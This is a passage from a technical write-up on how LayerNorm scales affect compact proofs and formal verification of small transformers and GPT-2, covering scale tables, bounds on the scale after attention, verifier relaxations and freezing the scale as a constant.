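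To turn worst cases into an accuracy, the program limits the smaller tokens to at most T. If the worst case is negative for every wrong answer, the model is right on all sequences of that type. There are C(n−1,k) · (T+1)ᵏ such sequences with n positions, where C(n−1,k) counts the ways to choose the k positions. The program finds the largest T that works for each q, m and k, adds up the sequences, and divides by Vⁿ. This count misses some correct sequences, because one bad token rules out every larger token.

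### What the position-by-position proof costs

Treating each wrong answer separately means going through the combinations of query, correct answer, wrong answer and key token, which gives on the order of V⁴·n terms. For Max-of-4 that is about 16.5 million terms, nearly as many as there are sequences, though each term takes a few operations instead of a run of the model.

A version that needs less computation first takes the worst wrong answer for D and for each r(t,j) separately, similar to a step in the cubic proof. This introduces some slack because the worst wrong answer may differ between the direct path and the head, but the direct path matters little in the published models. This version has about 262,000 terms for Max-of-4 and 1.7 million for Max-of-20. Including the sorting, its computation grows as V³·n·log n, compared with V³·n² for the cubic proof.

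The exact scale therefore doesn't raise the power of V in a cubic-time proof for one head. The slower growth with context doesn't come from LayerNorm, since the same derivation works for a model without it. The accuracy the method would certify on a trained model is unknown.

With GPT-2's vocabulary and context, V³·n is about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ for a single query position. A processor that does 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 20 minutes for that many multiplications, and about two weeks for all 1,024 query positions. This is slow but possible, so vocabulary size alone does not rule out such a proof.

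The restriction to one head is more serious. Each head has its own softmax denominator, and multiplying through by two denominators produces a term for every pair of positions. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in its first layer, so the sum would run over combinations of 12 positions. Bounding each head separately would avoid this, but it is again a relaxation, because it allows a position to hold one token for the first head and a different token for the second.

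### What scaling does to low-rank shortcuts

Some subcubic proofs use singular value decomposition to avoid multiplying out the full table of token scores. The decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each a column multiplied by a row, and each pattern's singular value measures its strength. In the Max-of-4 models, the first singular value of the token scores is about 7,800 and the second is about 13. The dominant pattern is nearly the same for every query and rises with the key token, so larger numbers get more attention. A proof can compute this pattern exactly and bound the rest.

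The bound on the remainder depends heavily on the method. After removing the leading patterns from the score table and its factors, Gross and colleagues found that two entries in the same row of the remainder differed by at most about 2. A bound from the remainder's largest singular value gave about 12. Bounding the four factors separately and multiplying the results gave 47. A measure of matrix size that takes even less computation gave 2,670, which is too loose to be useful.

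Dividing by the LayerNorm scales multiplies each row and each column of the score matrix by a positive number. This doesn't change the rank, but it can change the singular values. For example, the matrix with rows (10, 10) and (1, −1) has perpendicular rows, so its singular values are the lengths of the rows, 14.1 and 1.41, and the first pattern is ten times as strong as the second. Dividing the first row by 10 gives (1, 1) and (1, −1). The rank is still two, but both singular values are now 1.41, so a proof that keeps only one pattern discards another that is equally strong.

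The damage is limited when the scales are similar. If all scales lie between σ_min and σ_max, the ratio of the first singular value to the second falls by at most a factor of (σ_max/σ_min)². In the Max-of-4 models, this singular value ratio is about 620. Scales between 3 and 5 could reduce it to about 223, which would still leave one dominant pattern.

The quick-to-compute bound can also include the scales. Without LayerNorm, any two entries in the same row of the remainder differ by at most √2 times the remainder's largest singular value. With scales σ₁ and σ₂ for the two keys and σ_q for the query, all of which a program can look up, the factor √2 becomes √(1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)/σ_q.

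When the LayerNorm scale differs between queries, a proof could no longer use one dominant attention pattern for every query. In the published models, each step of the key token raises the attention score by about 1.24, which multiplies the attention weight by 3.4. If this held for a query with a scale of 3, then for a query with a scale of 5 and the same numerators, each step would raise the score by only 0.74 and multiply the weight by 2.1.

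The keys' scales also prevent a useful cancellation. Without LayerNorm, a constant added to every score cancels in the softmax. Dividing by σ(t,j) turns the constant into a different number for each key, so the proof has to include it.

### Position vectors of nearly constant length

In GPT-2 the tie between token and position is weak, because the position vectors are nearly orthogonal to the token vectors and, past the first 100 positions or so, fairly constant in length. Gibson found the lengths stable in the small, medium and large versions of the model. For GPT-2 small, *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* puts the length at about 3.35. Writing C for the typical length, Gibson approximates the length of e_t + p_i by √(|e_t|² + C²), which no longer depends on i. In the notation of the scale table,

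σ̂(t)² = (|e_t|² + C²)/d + ε.

Gibson suggests that this stability helps the model by keeping content and position from interfering with each other through LayerNorm. If so, the same stability should be useful for position-like information that a model builds itself, such as the number of the current sentence. Vectors for sentence and paragraph number that were orthogonal and constant in length would each add only a constant under the square root. Gibson's plots do not test whether training favours such vectors.

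If the scale depends only on the token, the score becomes a_t/σ̂(t) + b_i/σ̂(t). This doesn't separate completely, because the position part is still divided by the token's scale. But σ̂(t) is positive, so the positions rank in the same order for every token, and the program can again find the highest score in V + n steps.

*Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* also replaces the scale in the position part with an average over tokens, which introduces a relative error of at most about 15% in the scale. The effect of this error depends on the size of the position part. When the query is at position 500, in the middle of the context, the position part is near 0 and the error hardly matters. At position 1,000, near the end, the position part is about 5, so the error could change the exponent by 0.75 and multiply or divide a token's unnormalized weight by as much as 2.1.

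### Turning the approximation into a proof step

A proof can use σ̂(t) if it also carries a bound on the error. Suppose that σ̂(t)/σ(t,i) lies between 1 − δ and 1 + δ for every token and position. The bound then passes through attention in three steps, with the query's own scale kept exact:

1. Each true score differs from its approximation ŝ by at most δ·|ŝ|. Let η be the largest such difference.
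2. In the worst case, the scores of one group of positions all rise by η and the others all fall by η. This multiplies the group's odds by e^(2η), so its share of the attention grows by at most tanh(η/2), which is about η/2 when η is small.
3. The true Δ therefore differs from the approximate one by at most tanh(η/2) · (r̂_max − r̂_min) + δ · |r̂|_max, where r̂ is the approximate version of r. The second term is there because r also contains a division by σ.

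If the approximate Δ is below zero by more than this amount, the true Δ is negative as well, and the model answers correctly.

The first of two ways to get δ is to extend the earlier bound, which uses the largest cosine κ, to position vectors of unequal length. The ratio σ(t,i)²/σ̂(t)² is at least (1 − κ) times the smaller of 1 and |p_i|²/C², and at most (1 + κ) times the larger. If we use GPT-2's κ of 0.15 and assume that position lengths are within 5% of C, δ is about 0.14. For scores of size 5, η is then 0.7 and a third of the attention could move, so the bound is too loose to be of much use.

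The other way is to compute δ from the scale table by comparing σ̂(t) with every entry and keeping the largest error. This is usually the better choice, since the table is feasible even for GPT-2. With a δ of 0.02 and scores of size 5, at most 5% of the attention would move.

Sharp attention needs a far smaller δ. Scores in the Max-of-4 models rise by 1.24 per step over 63 steps, a range of about 78, so some scores must be at least 39 in size. If the scores for 62 and 63 were that large, errors of 2% in opposite directions could change the gap between them by about 1.5. The gap is only 1.24, so the proof could no longer rule out that the head attends more to 62 than to 63. The full table takes little compute for a model this small anyway.

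The first 100 positions and the last one need separate treatment in either case. *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix* also has plots in which the first and last position vectors lie apart from the curve that the others follow. A proof could use exact scales for those 101 positions and σ̂(t) for the other 923. It would then handle 102 scales per token instead of 1,024, and δ would only have to cover the positions where the lengths are stable.

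### Averages over long contexts

A theorem about accuracy doesn't need a worst-case bound for every sequence. *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* suggests sorting a toy model's inputs by the size of their softmax denominator and using a concentration inequality, which bounds how often a sum of random terms strays far from its average. A proof could then treat the denominator as nearly constant for most sequences and count the rest as errors.

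This works best when a head spreads its attention widely. If tokens are drawn independently and a head's position pattern gives equal weight to m positions, the denominator's variance relative to that pattern is 1/m of the variance for a single token. Six heads in GPT-2's first layer average over roughly the last 50 tokens, and for such heads a longer input can make the denominator easier to bound. In Max-of-K, the tokens are independent because every sequence is equally likely, but the head concentrates on the largest numbers, so little averaging takes place. Tokens in real text are not independent, so the 1/m result does not directly apply there, even to heads that average widely.

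## Normalizations after the first attention layer

The scale table gives the exact scale for one LayerNorm. GPT-2 small has 24 more, and each is applied to a residual stream that already contains attention output. That output depends on earlier tokens as well as the current one, so a table of σ values soon becomes as large as the set of inputs on which a compact proof is meant to avoid running the model.

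### The number of distinct inputs

Each position attends only to itself and to earlier positions, so after one attention layer the vector at position i can be different for every sequence of i tokens. With a vocabulary of 64, the counts are:

| Position | Possible vectors before attention | Possible vectors after one attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 64 |
| 2 | 64 | 4,096 |
| 3 | 64 | 262,144 |
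| 4 | 64 | 16,777,216 |

At the last position of a four-token input, the table would have one row for every possible sequence, so filling it in would amount to a brute-force proof. Later layers don't add rows, because the vector at each position already depends on every token that position can attend to.

Symmetry helps only a little. Even if attention ignored position completely, so that the order of the earlier tokens didn't matter, the count at position 4 would fall from 16.8 million to 2.9 million.

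At the first position, σ can be computed exactly at every depth because that position can attend only to itself. Running GPT-2 small on each of its 50,257 possible one-token inputs gives the exact σ there for all 25 normalizations. Treating this position separately helps because its σ is an outlier that would widen any interval that included it. The same method would take 2.5 billion runs for the second position and more than 10¹⁴ for the third.

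In theory, the finite lookup table from *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* covers LayerNorm at any depth, as long as each value has a fixed number of bits. If the number of bits grows with the input length, no fixed table is enough, so the paper instead uses the fact that constant-depth circuits with gates that can count can also add, divide and take square roots. Both arguments assume fixed-point numbers, and the paper says that its results may not carry over to floating point, which real models use.

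A proof about a particular model would have to check every row of the table, and there are far more rows than sequences in the Max-of-4 task. The useful exact results for normalizations after attention come from algebra instead.

### The final normalization often doesn't matter

If the final normalization has no bias, as is usual with RMSNorm, then after folding, the logits are fixed linear functions of the stream, all divided by the same σ. Since σ is positive, dividing by it doesn't change which logit is largest. A proof about accuracy can therefore omit the final division without loss.

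A proof about log-loss cannot ignore σ, because σ affects how confident the model is. Suppose the logits before division by σ are 6, 3 and 0. If σ is 3, they become 2, 1 and 0, and the top token gets a probability of 67%. If that token is correct, the log-loss is 0.41. With a σ of 1, the probability would be 95% and the loss 0.05. When the top token is correct, a larger σ always means a larger loss, so an upper bound on the loss needs only an upper bound on σ.

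GPT-2's final normalization has a bias. Let m be the correct token and w a wrong one. The logit of w minus the logit of m is a·x/σ + c, where x is the centred stream, a is the difference between the two folded unembedding columns, and c is the difference that the bias contributes. Multiplying by σ doesn't change the sign, so the model prefers m exactly when

a·x + σc < 0.

If a·x and c are both negative, the model prefers m for any σ. If they have opposite signs, the proof needs only an upper or a lower bound on σ, not both. For example, with a·x = −4 and c = 1, the model is right as long as σ is below 4. If both signs are flipped, so that a·x = 4 and c = −1, σ must be above 4 instead.

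This also extends the position-by-position proof for one-head models, which assumed no final normalization. Without a bias, the proof works unchanged because it only uses the sign of the logit difference. With a bias, it still works, but as a bound. Both the original proof and the extension below are unpublished sketches.

Let y(t,j) be the stream that would result, with the skip path included, if the head put all its weight on token t at position j. The actual stream x is the average of these vectors, weighted by attention. The scale σ is a convex function of the stream, so its value at a weighted average is at most the weighted average of its values. If c is positive, a·x + σ(x)c is therefore at most the weighted average of a·y + σ(y)c. This average has one term per position, so the rest of the proof works as before.

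If c is negative, the proof needs a lower bound on σ. For any vector u of length 1, σ(x) is at least u·x/√d. This bound is linear in x, so it also splits into one term per position. The program can search for the u that gives the tightest bound. Every such u gives a valid bound, so a careless search only makes the bound looser.

### ReLU lets the scale through, but the skip path doesn't

An MLP layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, adds a bias b, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry and multiplies by a second matrix. If the nonlinear function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by zero, then dividing by a positive number before or after it makes no difference:

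ReLU(Wx/σ + b) = ReLU(Wx + σb)/σ.

For a single neuron with Wx = 6, b = −1 and σ = 3, ReLU(Wx/σ + b) = ReLU(2 − 1) = 1 and ReLU(Wx + σb)/σ = ReLU(6 − 3)/3 = 1. If the MLP has no bias, σ does not affect which neurons are active.

The identity holds only for ReLU and close relatives. It fails for GELU, the smooth version of ReLU used in GPT-2, because GELU(2)/2 is 0.98 but GELU(1) is 0.84.

Even with ReLU, σ doesn't disappear from the model. In a pre-LayerNorm transformer the MLP's output is added to the unnormalized stream. Leaving out the output bias and writing W′ for the second matrix, the new stream is

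x + W′ ReLU(Wx + σb)/σ.

Multiplying everything by σ clears the fraction but puts a factor of σ in front of the skip path. In the example above, doubling x doubles σ to 6 and doubles the value on the skip path, but the neuron's output stays at 1. The scale therefore determines how much the MLP's output contributes relative to the rest of the stream.

A proof can ignore σ in one situation. Suppose neither the MLP nor the final normalization has a bias. If the skip path and the MLP's output both favour the correct token over a wrong one, any positive mixture of them does too. If they disagree, the answer depends on σ.

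The scale can cancel in a post-LayerNorm transformer such as the original BERT, where each LayerNorm follows the addition of the skip path and the layer's output. The MLP and the skip path around it then start from the same normalized vector, so both contain the factor 1/σ. With ReLU and no biases, this factor multiplies the whole sum, and the next LayerNorm removes it, apart from the tiny effect of ε. Biases break the cancellation, and so does attention, because it mixes vectors from positions with different scales.

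### Bounding the scale after attention

Where σ does matter, a proof needs bounds on it. For one attention head with a fixed query token, as before, the stream after attention is a weighted average of the vectors y(t,j), so it lies in their convex hull, the smallest convex set containing them. Bounds on σ that hold over the whole hull are therefore valid, but they may be loose because the hull also contains averages that softmax would never produce.

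The largest σ on the hull is easy to find because σ is convex and so reaches its maximum at a corner. The program computes σ at each corner y(t,j) and takes the largest. Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, uses the closely related fact that averaging by attention never produces a vector longer than the longest one it averages. A Max-of-4 model has 64 queries with 256 corners each, so the program checks 16,384 vectors, as many as there are attention scores.

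The smallest σ is harder because it can occur anywhere in the hull. For example, in a stream of width 4, with ε ignored, the skip path might carry (1, 1, −1, −1). The head can attend to two tokens, which add (4, −4, 0, 0) and (−4, 4, 0, 0).

| Weight on the first token | Stream after attention | σ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, −3, −1, −1) | 3 |
| 3/4 | (3, −1, −1, −1) | 1.73 |
| 1/2 | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 1 |
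| 0 | (−3, 5, −1, −1) | 3 |

Both corners have a σ of 3, but σ falls to 1 when the head divides its attention equally, because the two value vectors cancel. A proof that took the smallest σ among the corners would be wrong. If the skip path were zero as well, σ would fall to √ε, which is about 0.003 in GPT-2, and LayerNorm would multiply whatever remained by about 316.

Finding the smallest σ means finding the point of the hull closest to the origin, a standard convex optimization problem called the minimum-norm problem. For any unit vector u, the smallest value of u·y over the corners, divided by √d, is a lower bound on σ, so the proof doesn't rely on the optimizer being correct. In the example, u = (½, ½, −½, −½) gives u·y = 2 at both corners, so σ is at least 2/√4 = 1, which is exactly the minimum.

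With several heads, the stream is the skip path plus one weighted average for each head. Extending the lower bound takes little compute, because the program can find the smallest u·v for each head separately and add the results. For the upper bound, it can add the lengths of the longest vectors. Finding the exact maximum would require checking combinations of one corner from each head, and there would be many of these in GPT-2 small, which has 12 heads per layer.

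Knowing how the model works can give much better bounds than the hull. In Max-of-K, the head puts most of its weight on the largest number. If one token gets all but a fraction κ of the attention, the stream is close to that token's corner, and σ differs from its value there by at most κ times the largest distance to another corner, divided by √d. If attention fell by a factor of 3.4 for each decrease of 1 in the number, as in the published Max-of-4 models, and the maximum were at least 4 larger than each of the other three numbers, κ would be at most 2.2%. With the vectors in the table, σ would then be between 2.87 and 3 instead of between 1 and 3. Inputs with another number close to the maximum would still need the wide interval.

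### Why bounds on the quotient should keep numerator and scale together

The next layer reads the stream divided by σ, so the proof needs bounds on that quotient. In the example, the first entry of the stream ranges from −3 to 5 and σ ranges from 1 to 3. Using these ranges separately gives an upper bound of 5 on the first normalized entry. Its true maximum is √3, or about 1.73, which occurs when the first token has three quarters of the attention. Checking only the corners would miss this maximum, because the values there are 5/3 and −1.

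The value √3 is a general limit for width 4. Zhang and colleagues show that no entry of a normalized vector of width d can exceed √(d − 1) in size. The entries of such a vector add up to zero, and their squares add up to d. If one entry is z, the others add up to −z, so their squares add up to at least z²/(d − 1). Therefore z² + z²/(d − 1) is at most d, which gives z² ≤ d − 1. The constant ε can only make the entries smaller. After multiplying by the gain γ and before adding the bias, the limit is |γ|√(d − 1).

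This limit holds for every possible input, so errors from earlier layers cannot weaken it. It is also far from typical values, since normalized entries have a root mean square of 1, while the limit is 5.6 at the width of the Max-of-4 models and 27.7 at that of GPT-2 small.

When the hull is known, a proof can bound a·x/σ more tightly by evaluating the numerator and σ on the same stream. To show that a·x/σ is at most a positive number τ, it is enough to show that a·x − τσ is never positive. This test has the same form as the one for a final normalization with a bias, so the same linear lower bound on σ applies. The program can lower τ until the test fails.

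### Relaxations in current verifiers

Zhang and colleagues use the input-independent limit when they certify attention near a single input. Their method uses a constrained polynomial zonotope, which is a set of points that each equal a centre plus a weighted sum of fixed vectors. The weights are products of variables between −1 and 1, and equations between the variables can rule out some combinations of their values. This format represents matrix multiplications and the products of queries and keys exactly, but softmax, LayerNorm and the MLP's nonlinear function need extra error terms.

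The experiment tested the two structural facts the method uses, one about LayerNorm and one about softmax, on a two-layer transformer of width 8. The figures are average widths of the interval for the model's output, so smaller is better. The radius is the largest change allowed in each entry of the embeddings.

| Facts used | Radius 0.01 | Radius 0.02 | Radius 0.05 | Radius 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
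| Neither | 1.10 | 11.5 | 196.7 | 4,481 |
| LayerNorm limit only | 1.10 | 7.3 | 7.7 | 8.3 |
| Attention weights sum to one | 0.70 | 3.6 | 32.2 | 656 |
| Both | 0.70 | 4.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 |

The LayerNorm limit has no effect at the smallest radius. At the largest, it keeps the interval from becoming extremely wide, but the interval then hardly depends on the radius and so gives little information about the neighbourhood.

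The limit applies only to LayerNorm's output. In a post-LayerNorm model, every block ends with a normalization, so accumulated error in the stream cannot exceed the limit at the end of a block. A pre-LayerNorm model such as GPT-2 normalizes only a copy of the stream, so the error in the stream itself carries over to the next layer.

In BERT-tiny, a small post-LayerNorm model, Zhang and colleagues apply no normalization between the perturbed embeddings and the first layer's attention scores, so these scores are exact quadratic functions of the perturbation. GPT-2 applies its first normalization before computing the scores, which adds an error term.

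The method was tested on each model by measuring how often it certifies that the position with the most attention stays the same throughout the neighbourhood. This rate was compared with the share of cases in which a search found no counterexample, which is an upper limit on what any valid method could certify.

| Model and layer | Radius | Certified | No counterexample found | Certified by interval arithmetic |
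|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-tiny, second layer | 0.002 | 92.5% | 95.0% | 3.8% |
| GPT-2 small, first layer | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | 52.3% |
| GPT-2 small, second layer | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | 26.9% |
| GPT-2 medium, second layer | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | 10.7% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the 30-point gap in GPT-2 small's second layer to their shortcut of tracking only 128 of the 6,144 directions in which the input can change.

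The results for later layers are not proofs, because the method approximates all earlier layers by a linear function and estimates the error from 30 sampled points, multiplied by a safety factor. When this factor was 1.5, an attack refuted two certificates for GPT-2's output. Raising it to 2 removed these failures and lowered the certified rate at the largest radius from 54% to 40%. In the fourth layer of a small synthetic model, the method certified 85% of 40 cases at a radius of 0.005, but the search found counterexamples in 20% of the same 40. If both figures are correct, at least two of the certificates are false.

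A proved bound on the same error is much larger. For the fourth layer at that radius, it is about 125, compared with a sampled estimate of 0.06.

The neighbourhoods are also small. A radius of 0.001 to 0.002 is 3% to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so the certificates don't cover replacing even one token. A compact proof has to cover every combination of tokens. These are much farther apart, and the approximations behind these rates would be far less accurate over those distances.

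Other recent work improves the verification of different parts of the transformer. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) tightens the bounds on products of queries and keys. It builds on earlier work by Shi and colleagues and, like that work, mostly tests models whose normalization doesn't compute a variance, which avoids the difficult division. For models with six layers, the new method certifies perturbations up to 3.6 times as large as the earlier method does, but takes about 85 times as long.

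Their idea could in principle help with LayerNorm, because dividing by σ is the same as multiplying by 1/σ. Recall the two possible inputs 2/1 and 6/3, for which separate bounds allowed a quotient of up to 6. With x for the numerator and y for 1/σ, x lies between 2 and 6 and y between 1/3 and 1. The product xy then has two linear upper bounds:

- x + 2y − 2, which gives 2 for the first input and 4.67 for the second.
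- x/3 + 6y − 2, which gives 4.67 for the first input and 2 for the second.

The earlier method always uses a bound of the first form, so it would bound the quotient at 4.67. Liu and colleagues allow any weighted average of the two forms and let an optimizer choose the weights. Equal weights give a bound of 3.33 for both inputs. The true value is 2, so this bound is too high by 1.33, compared with 2.67 for the earlier method.

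### How errors grow with depth

Bounds that are acceptable for one layer can become useless after several, because each layer can enlarge the error it receives. The Lipschitz constant measures this as the largest factor by which a function can increase the distance between two inputs. Emadi shows that LayerNorm's Lipschitz constant is at most the largest gain divided by √ε. With a gain of 1 and GPT-2's ε, this bound is 316.

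This figure allows for a σ close to zero. If a proof has established that σ is at least σ_min throughout a convex set, the constant on that set is at most the largest gain divided by σ_min. In a pre-LayerNorm model, Emadi bounds the constant of a complete layer by

(1 + L·A)(1 + L·M),

where L, A and M are the constants of LayerNorm, attention and the MLP. The 1 in each bracket comes from the skip path, which passes the existing error on unchanged.

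Suppose, for illustration, that A, M and all gains are 1. The possible magnification over GPT-2 small's 12 layers then depends very strongly on the lower bound for σ:

| Lower bound on σ | Bound on magnification in one layer | Over 12 layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 (from ε alone) | 100,000 | 10⁶⁰ |
| 1 | 4 | 17 million |
| 10 | 1.21 | 10 |

These are upper bounds, and real errors usually grow much less, but a proof has to use the bounds unless it shows that the errors cancel. For a post-LayerNorm layer, Emadi's bound is L²(1 + A)(1 + M), so the normalization multiplies the skip path's error too. If σ is large, this multiplication shrinks the error.

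Where errors come from can matter as much as how large they are. When Zhang and colleagues passed their sets through the four-layer model one layer at a time, the certified rate at a radius of 0.005 fell to 12.5% in the third layer and to zero in the fourth. In GPT-2 small it was already zero in the second layer. They found that a residue of about 6%, from LayerNorm and ReLU, accounted for 49% of the width of the score differences in the next attention layer. The method treated the errors in this residue as unrelated, and multiplying queries by keys multiplied these errors together. Giving each error its own variable let some of them cancel when the method subtracted one score from another.

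The compact proof in *Interactions between crosscoder features* bounds how far the network's true activations can be from the crosscoder's description of them, and this bound grows in the same way. If the error before a layer is at most E, the error after it is at most K·E plus a new error, where K is the layer's Lipschitz constant. With a new error of 0.01 at each of 24 steps, the total would be about 0.9 if K were 1.1 and about 170,000 if K were 2.

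The new errors in the experiments were large. In a language model trained on children's stories, replacing the first layer's MLP activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction preserved over 90% of that MLP's contribution to performance, but doing the same in the last layer preserved only 13%. These errors help explain why the bound for the full model was vacuous.

Adding LayerNorm to this proof would require a value of K for each normalization, and therefore a lower bound on σ that holds for every input the theorem covers.

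## Replacing the scale by a constant

Most of the difficulties with σ disappear if a fixed number c takes its place. Folding then removes LayerNorm completely, and a first-layer attention score separates into a token part and a position part again. Interpretability researchers call this freezing the scale. The word can refer to three procedures, which support very different theorems:

| What replaces σ | What one can prove |
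|---|---|
| Its value on one input | An exact identity, for that input only |
| One constant for all inputs | A theorem about a different model |
| One constant, plus a proved bound on how far σ strays from it | A theorem about the original model, with some slack |

### Freezing σ at its value on one input

In the folding example, the vector x = (7, 1, 1, −1) and the folded weights (1, 0, −1, 0) gave 6/σ = 6/3 = 2. Replacing σ with the constant 3 doesn't change the result for this x. For the doubled vector (14, 2, 2, −2), the constant gives 12/3 = 4, but the true value is still 2.

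*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) applies this kind of freezing to entire language models, including versions of Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3. For a given input sequence, Golden fixes every normalization's divisor, every attention weight and the nonlinear factor in every MLP at their values on that sequence. This leaves one matrix for each input token. Multiplying each token's embedding by its matrix and adding the results reproduces the model's output vector with a relative error of about one in a million in 32-bit arithmetic. The matrices are specific to that sequence and don't reproduce the output even for nearby inputs.

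In a single LayerNorm, if x grows by 1%, σ also grows by 1% (ignoring ε), so the output stays the same. With σ frozen, the output grows by 1%. The frozen version is therefore wrong even for tiny steps in the direction of x. It is right for small steps perpendicular to x, because such steps barely change the vector's length, as Nanda points out in *Attribution Patching*.

Researchers use this method to trace how a model arrives at one particular answer. For example, *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) holds normalization, attention and the MLP nonlinearities constant while calculating how strongly one internal feature influences another. The method helps little in a compact proof, because finding the σ values for an input generally means running the model on that input, and doing so for every input is brute force. The exception is the first normalization, where freezing each of the V·n values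 separately gives the scale table.

Even on a single input, the identity does not give the effect of removing part of the model. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, compared the two for the attention heads of GPT-2 small. They calculated each head's contribution to the correct token's logit with the final σ frozen, then subtracted the head's output from the final stream, recomputed σ and measured the actual change in the logit. The average gap between the two figures was 49% of the average size of the actual change.

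### Using one constant for all inputs

Replacing a normalization's scale with the same constant c for every input produces a different model, and a theorem about that model need not hold for the original. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) removes LayerNorm from a GPT-2-sized model, makes several other changes, and proves facts about how a small part of the modified model chooses a closing quotation mark. Somani states that these proofs apply only to the modified model.

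An accuracy theorem about the frozen model can carry over to the original if the two rarely disagree. If the frozen model is right on a share A of inputs, and the two models give different answers on a share P, then the original is right on at least A − P. Running both models on random inputs gives an estimate of P, and Hoeffding's inequality bounds the estimate's likely error. With 10,000 independent samples, the probability that P exceeds the observed rate by more than 2.63 percentage points is at most one in a million. This is strong evidence about the original model's accuracy, but not a proof.

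P can also be very large. Baroni and colleagues found that replacing all of GPT-2's scales with their averages simultaneously ruins the model's performance, so they replaced them one at a time and fine-tuned the model between replacements.

P is zero if the only frozen scale is the one in a final normalization without a bias, because that scale never affects the model's answer.

### Bounding the error

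To get a theorem about the original model, we can keep track of what the constant leaves out:

x/σ = x/c + x(1/σ − 1/c).

The first term is the frozen version and the second is the error. Both point along x, so the error amounts to a single number ρ:

x/σ = (x/c)(1 + ρ), with ρ = c/σ − 1.

If σ lies between a and b for every input the theorem covers, then ρ lies between c/b − 1 and c/a − 1. The constant with the smallest worst-case error is c = 2ab/(a + b), for which |ρ| is at most (b − a)/(b + a).

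Gibson's range for the first normalization of GPT-2 small is 0.15 to 0.175. With the midpoint c = 0.1625, ρ lies between −7.1% and 8.3%. The best constant, 0.1615, gives ±7.7%, so choosing c more carefully hardly helps.

An attention score contains the scale of the query and the scale of the key. Leaving out biases, and writing ŝ for the score with both scales frozen, the true score is

s = ŝ(1 + ρ_q)(1 + ρ_k).

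A proof that handles one query at a time can use the exact query scale, leaving only the key's error of about 8%. A score of 10 can then move by about 0.8. Softmax exponentiates the score, so the unnormalized attention weight can change by a factor of about e^0.8, or 2.2. If both scales are frozen, the true score can be anywhere from 8.6 to 11.7, and the unnormalized weight can be up to 5.7 times its frozen value.

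The query's error is less harmful than the key's. It multiplies all the scores for that query by the same factor, which makes attention sharper or flatter but leaves the positions in the same order. (This assumes that there is no query bias.) The key's error differs from position to position and can change the order. Suppose two keys have positive numerators N₁ and N₂, where N₁ is larger. We can be sure that the first key gets the higher score only if

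N₁/N₂ > b/a.

For Gibson's range, b/a is 1.17. If the frozen scores are 10 and 8.5, the order is certain, but if they are 10 and 9, the true order could be the reverse. This condition does not depend on the constant c, so no choice of c can fix the problem.

By the earlier bound, the share of attention that can move is at most tanh(η/2), where η is the largest error in any score. With η = 0.8, up to 38% of the attention could move. The same 8% does much less damage in the OV circuit, where it changes the vector that the head copies from each position by only 8%.

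In later layers, errors from several normalizations combine. A normalized vector has length about √d, so freezing the scale can shift it by up to √d·|σ/c − 1|, which is about 2.1 for GPT-2 small. The layer-by-layer error bound from *Interactions between crosscoder features* would include this as a new error at every normalization where σ has the same range. Freezing also does little to stop existing errors from growing. With a gain of 1, dividing by 0.1625 multiplies an existing error by 6.2, while the bound on this factor for the true LayerNorm is 6.7 when σ is at least 0.15.

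### Where the bounds on σ come from

Gibson's range is an observation, not a proved bound. For a theorem about all inputs, a and b must be the smallest and largest entries of the scale table, which covers rare tokens and the unusually long vector at the first position. A program that has computed the table already has the exact scales, so the only advantage of freezing them is simpler algebra.

After attention there is no short table, so a and b must come from bounds such as those based on the convex hull. In the earlier example with two value vectors that cancel, σ ranged from 1 to 3. The best constant is then 1.5, and the error can reach 50%.

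### Expanding around the mean scale

Gibson's refined approximation replaces the single constant with the mean scale at each position, averaged over tokens. The exponential of an attention score is a product of a factor for the token and a factor for the position. Let p̂ᵢ be the position factor calculated with the mean scale, and let Δᵢ be the mean scale divided by the true scale, minus 1. This is the same quantity as ρ, with the mean scale as c. The true position factor is then

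pᵢ = p̂ᵢ · exp(Δᵢ ln p̂ᵢ) = p̂ᵢ (1 + Δᵢ ln p̂ᵢ + (Δᵢ ln p̂ᵢ)²/2 + …).

Δ is the relative error of at most about 15% mentioned earlier. Its effect depends on ln p̂ᵢ, the position part of the score. This part grows with distance from the centre of the context, so the approximation is most sensitive far from the centre.

At the end of the context, the first two terms of the series are not enough. With Δ = 0.15 and ln p̂ = 5, they give a factor of 1.75, while the exact value is 2.12. Adding the third term gives 2.03. A proof would have to keep the exponential or bound the terms it drops.

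The series is useful because its second term is linear in Δ, so errors at different positions can average out in the sum that softmax divides by. To first order, the relative error that Δ causes in the sum of the position factors is a weighted average of Δⱼ ln p̂ⱼ. If the head spreads its attention evenly over 50 positions and the tokens are independent, the standard deviation of this average is at most 0.75/√50 ≈ 0.11. The sum is then typically within about 11% of its expected value, even though a single position's factor can be off by more than a factor of two.

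For GPT-2 this argument is heuristic, because the 15% is a measurement and tokens in real text are not independent. Gibson also drops the higher terms and takes typical softmax denominators from a sample text. Of the six heads that spread their attention over about 50 tokens, heads 6 and 8 have the least stable denominators, because these depend on how many keywords the text contains.

A later version of the approximation reduces the error where these heads attend most. It starts with the exact normalized vector that the earlier token would have at the query's position, then adds the difference between the two position vectors, divided by an approximate scale. The result is exact at the query's position and accurate nearby, where the difference is small.

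### Counting the inputs outside a band

A theorem about accuracy can hold despite some failures, so σ does not have to stay close to c on every input. Suppose σ lies in a band from a to b on all but a share F of inputs. Let S be the share of all inputs on which the frozen model is right by a margin larger than the error this band allows. The original model is then right on at least S − F of all inputs. Gross and colleagues also count an input as a failure whenever they cannot certify it, but here a concentration inequality bounds the number of failures without listing them.

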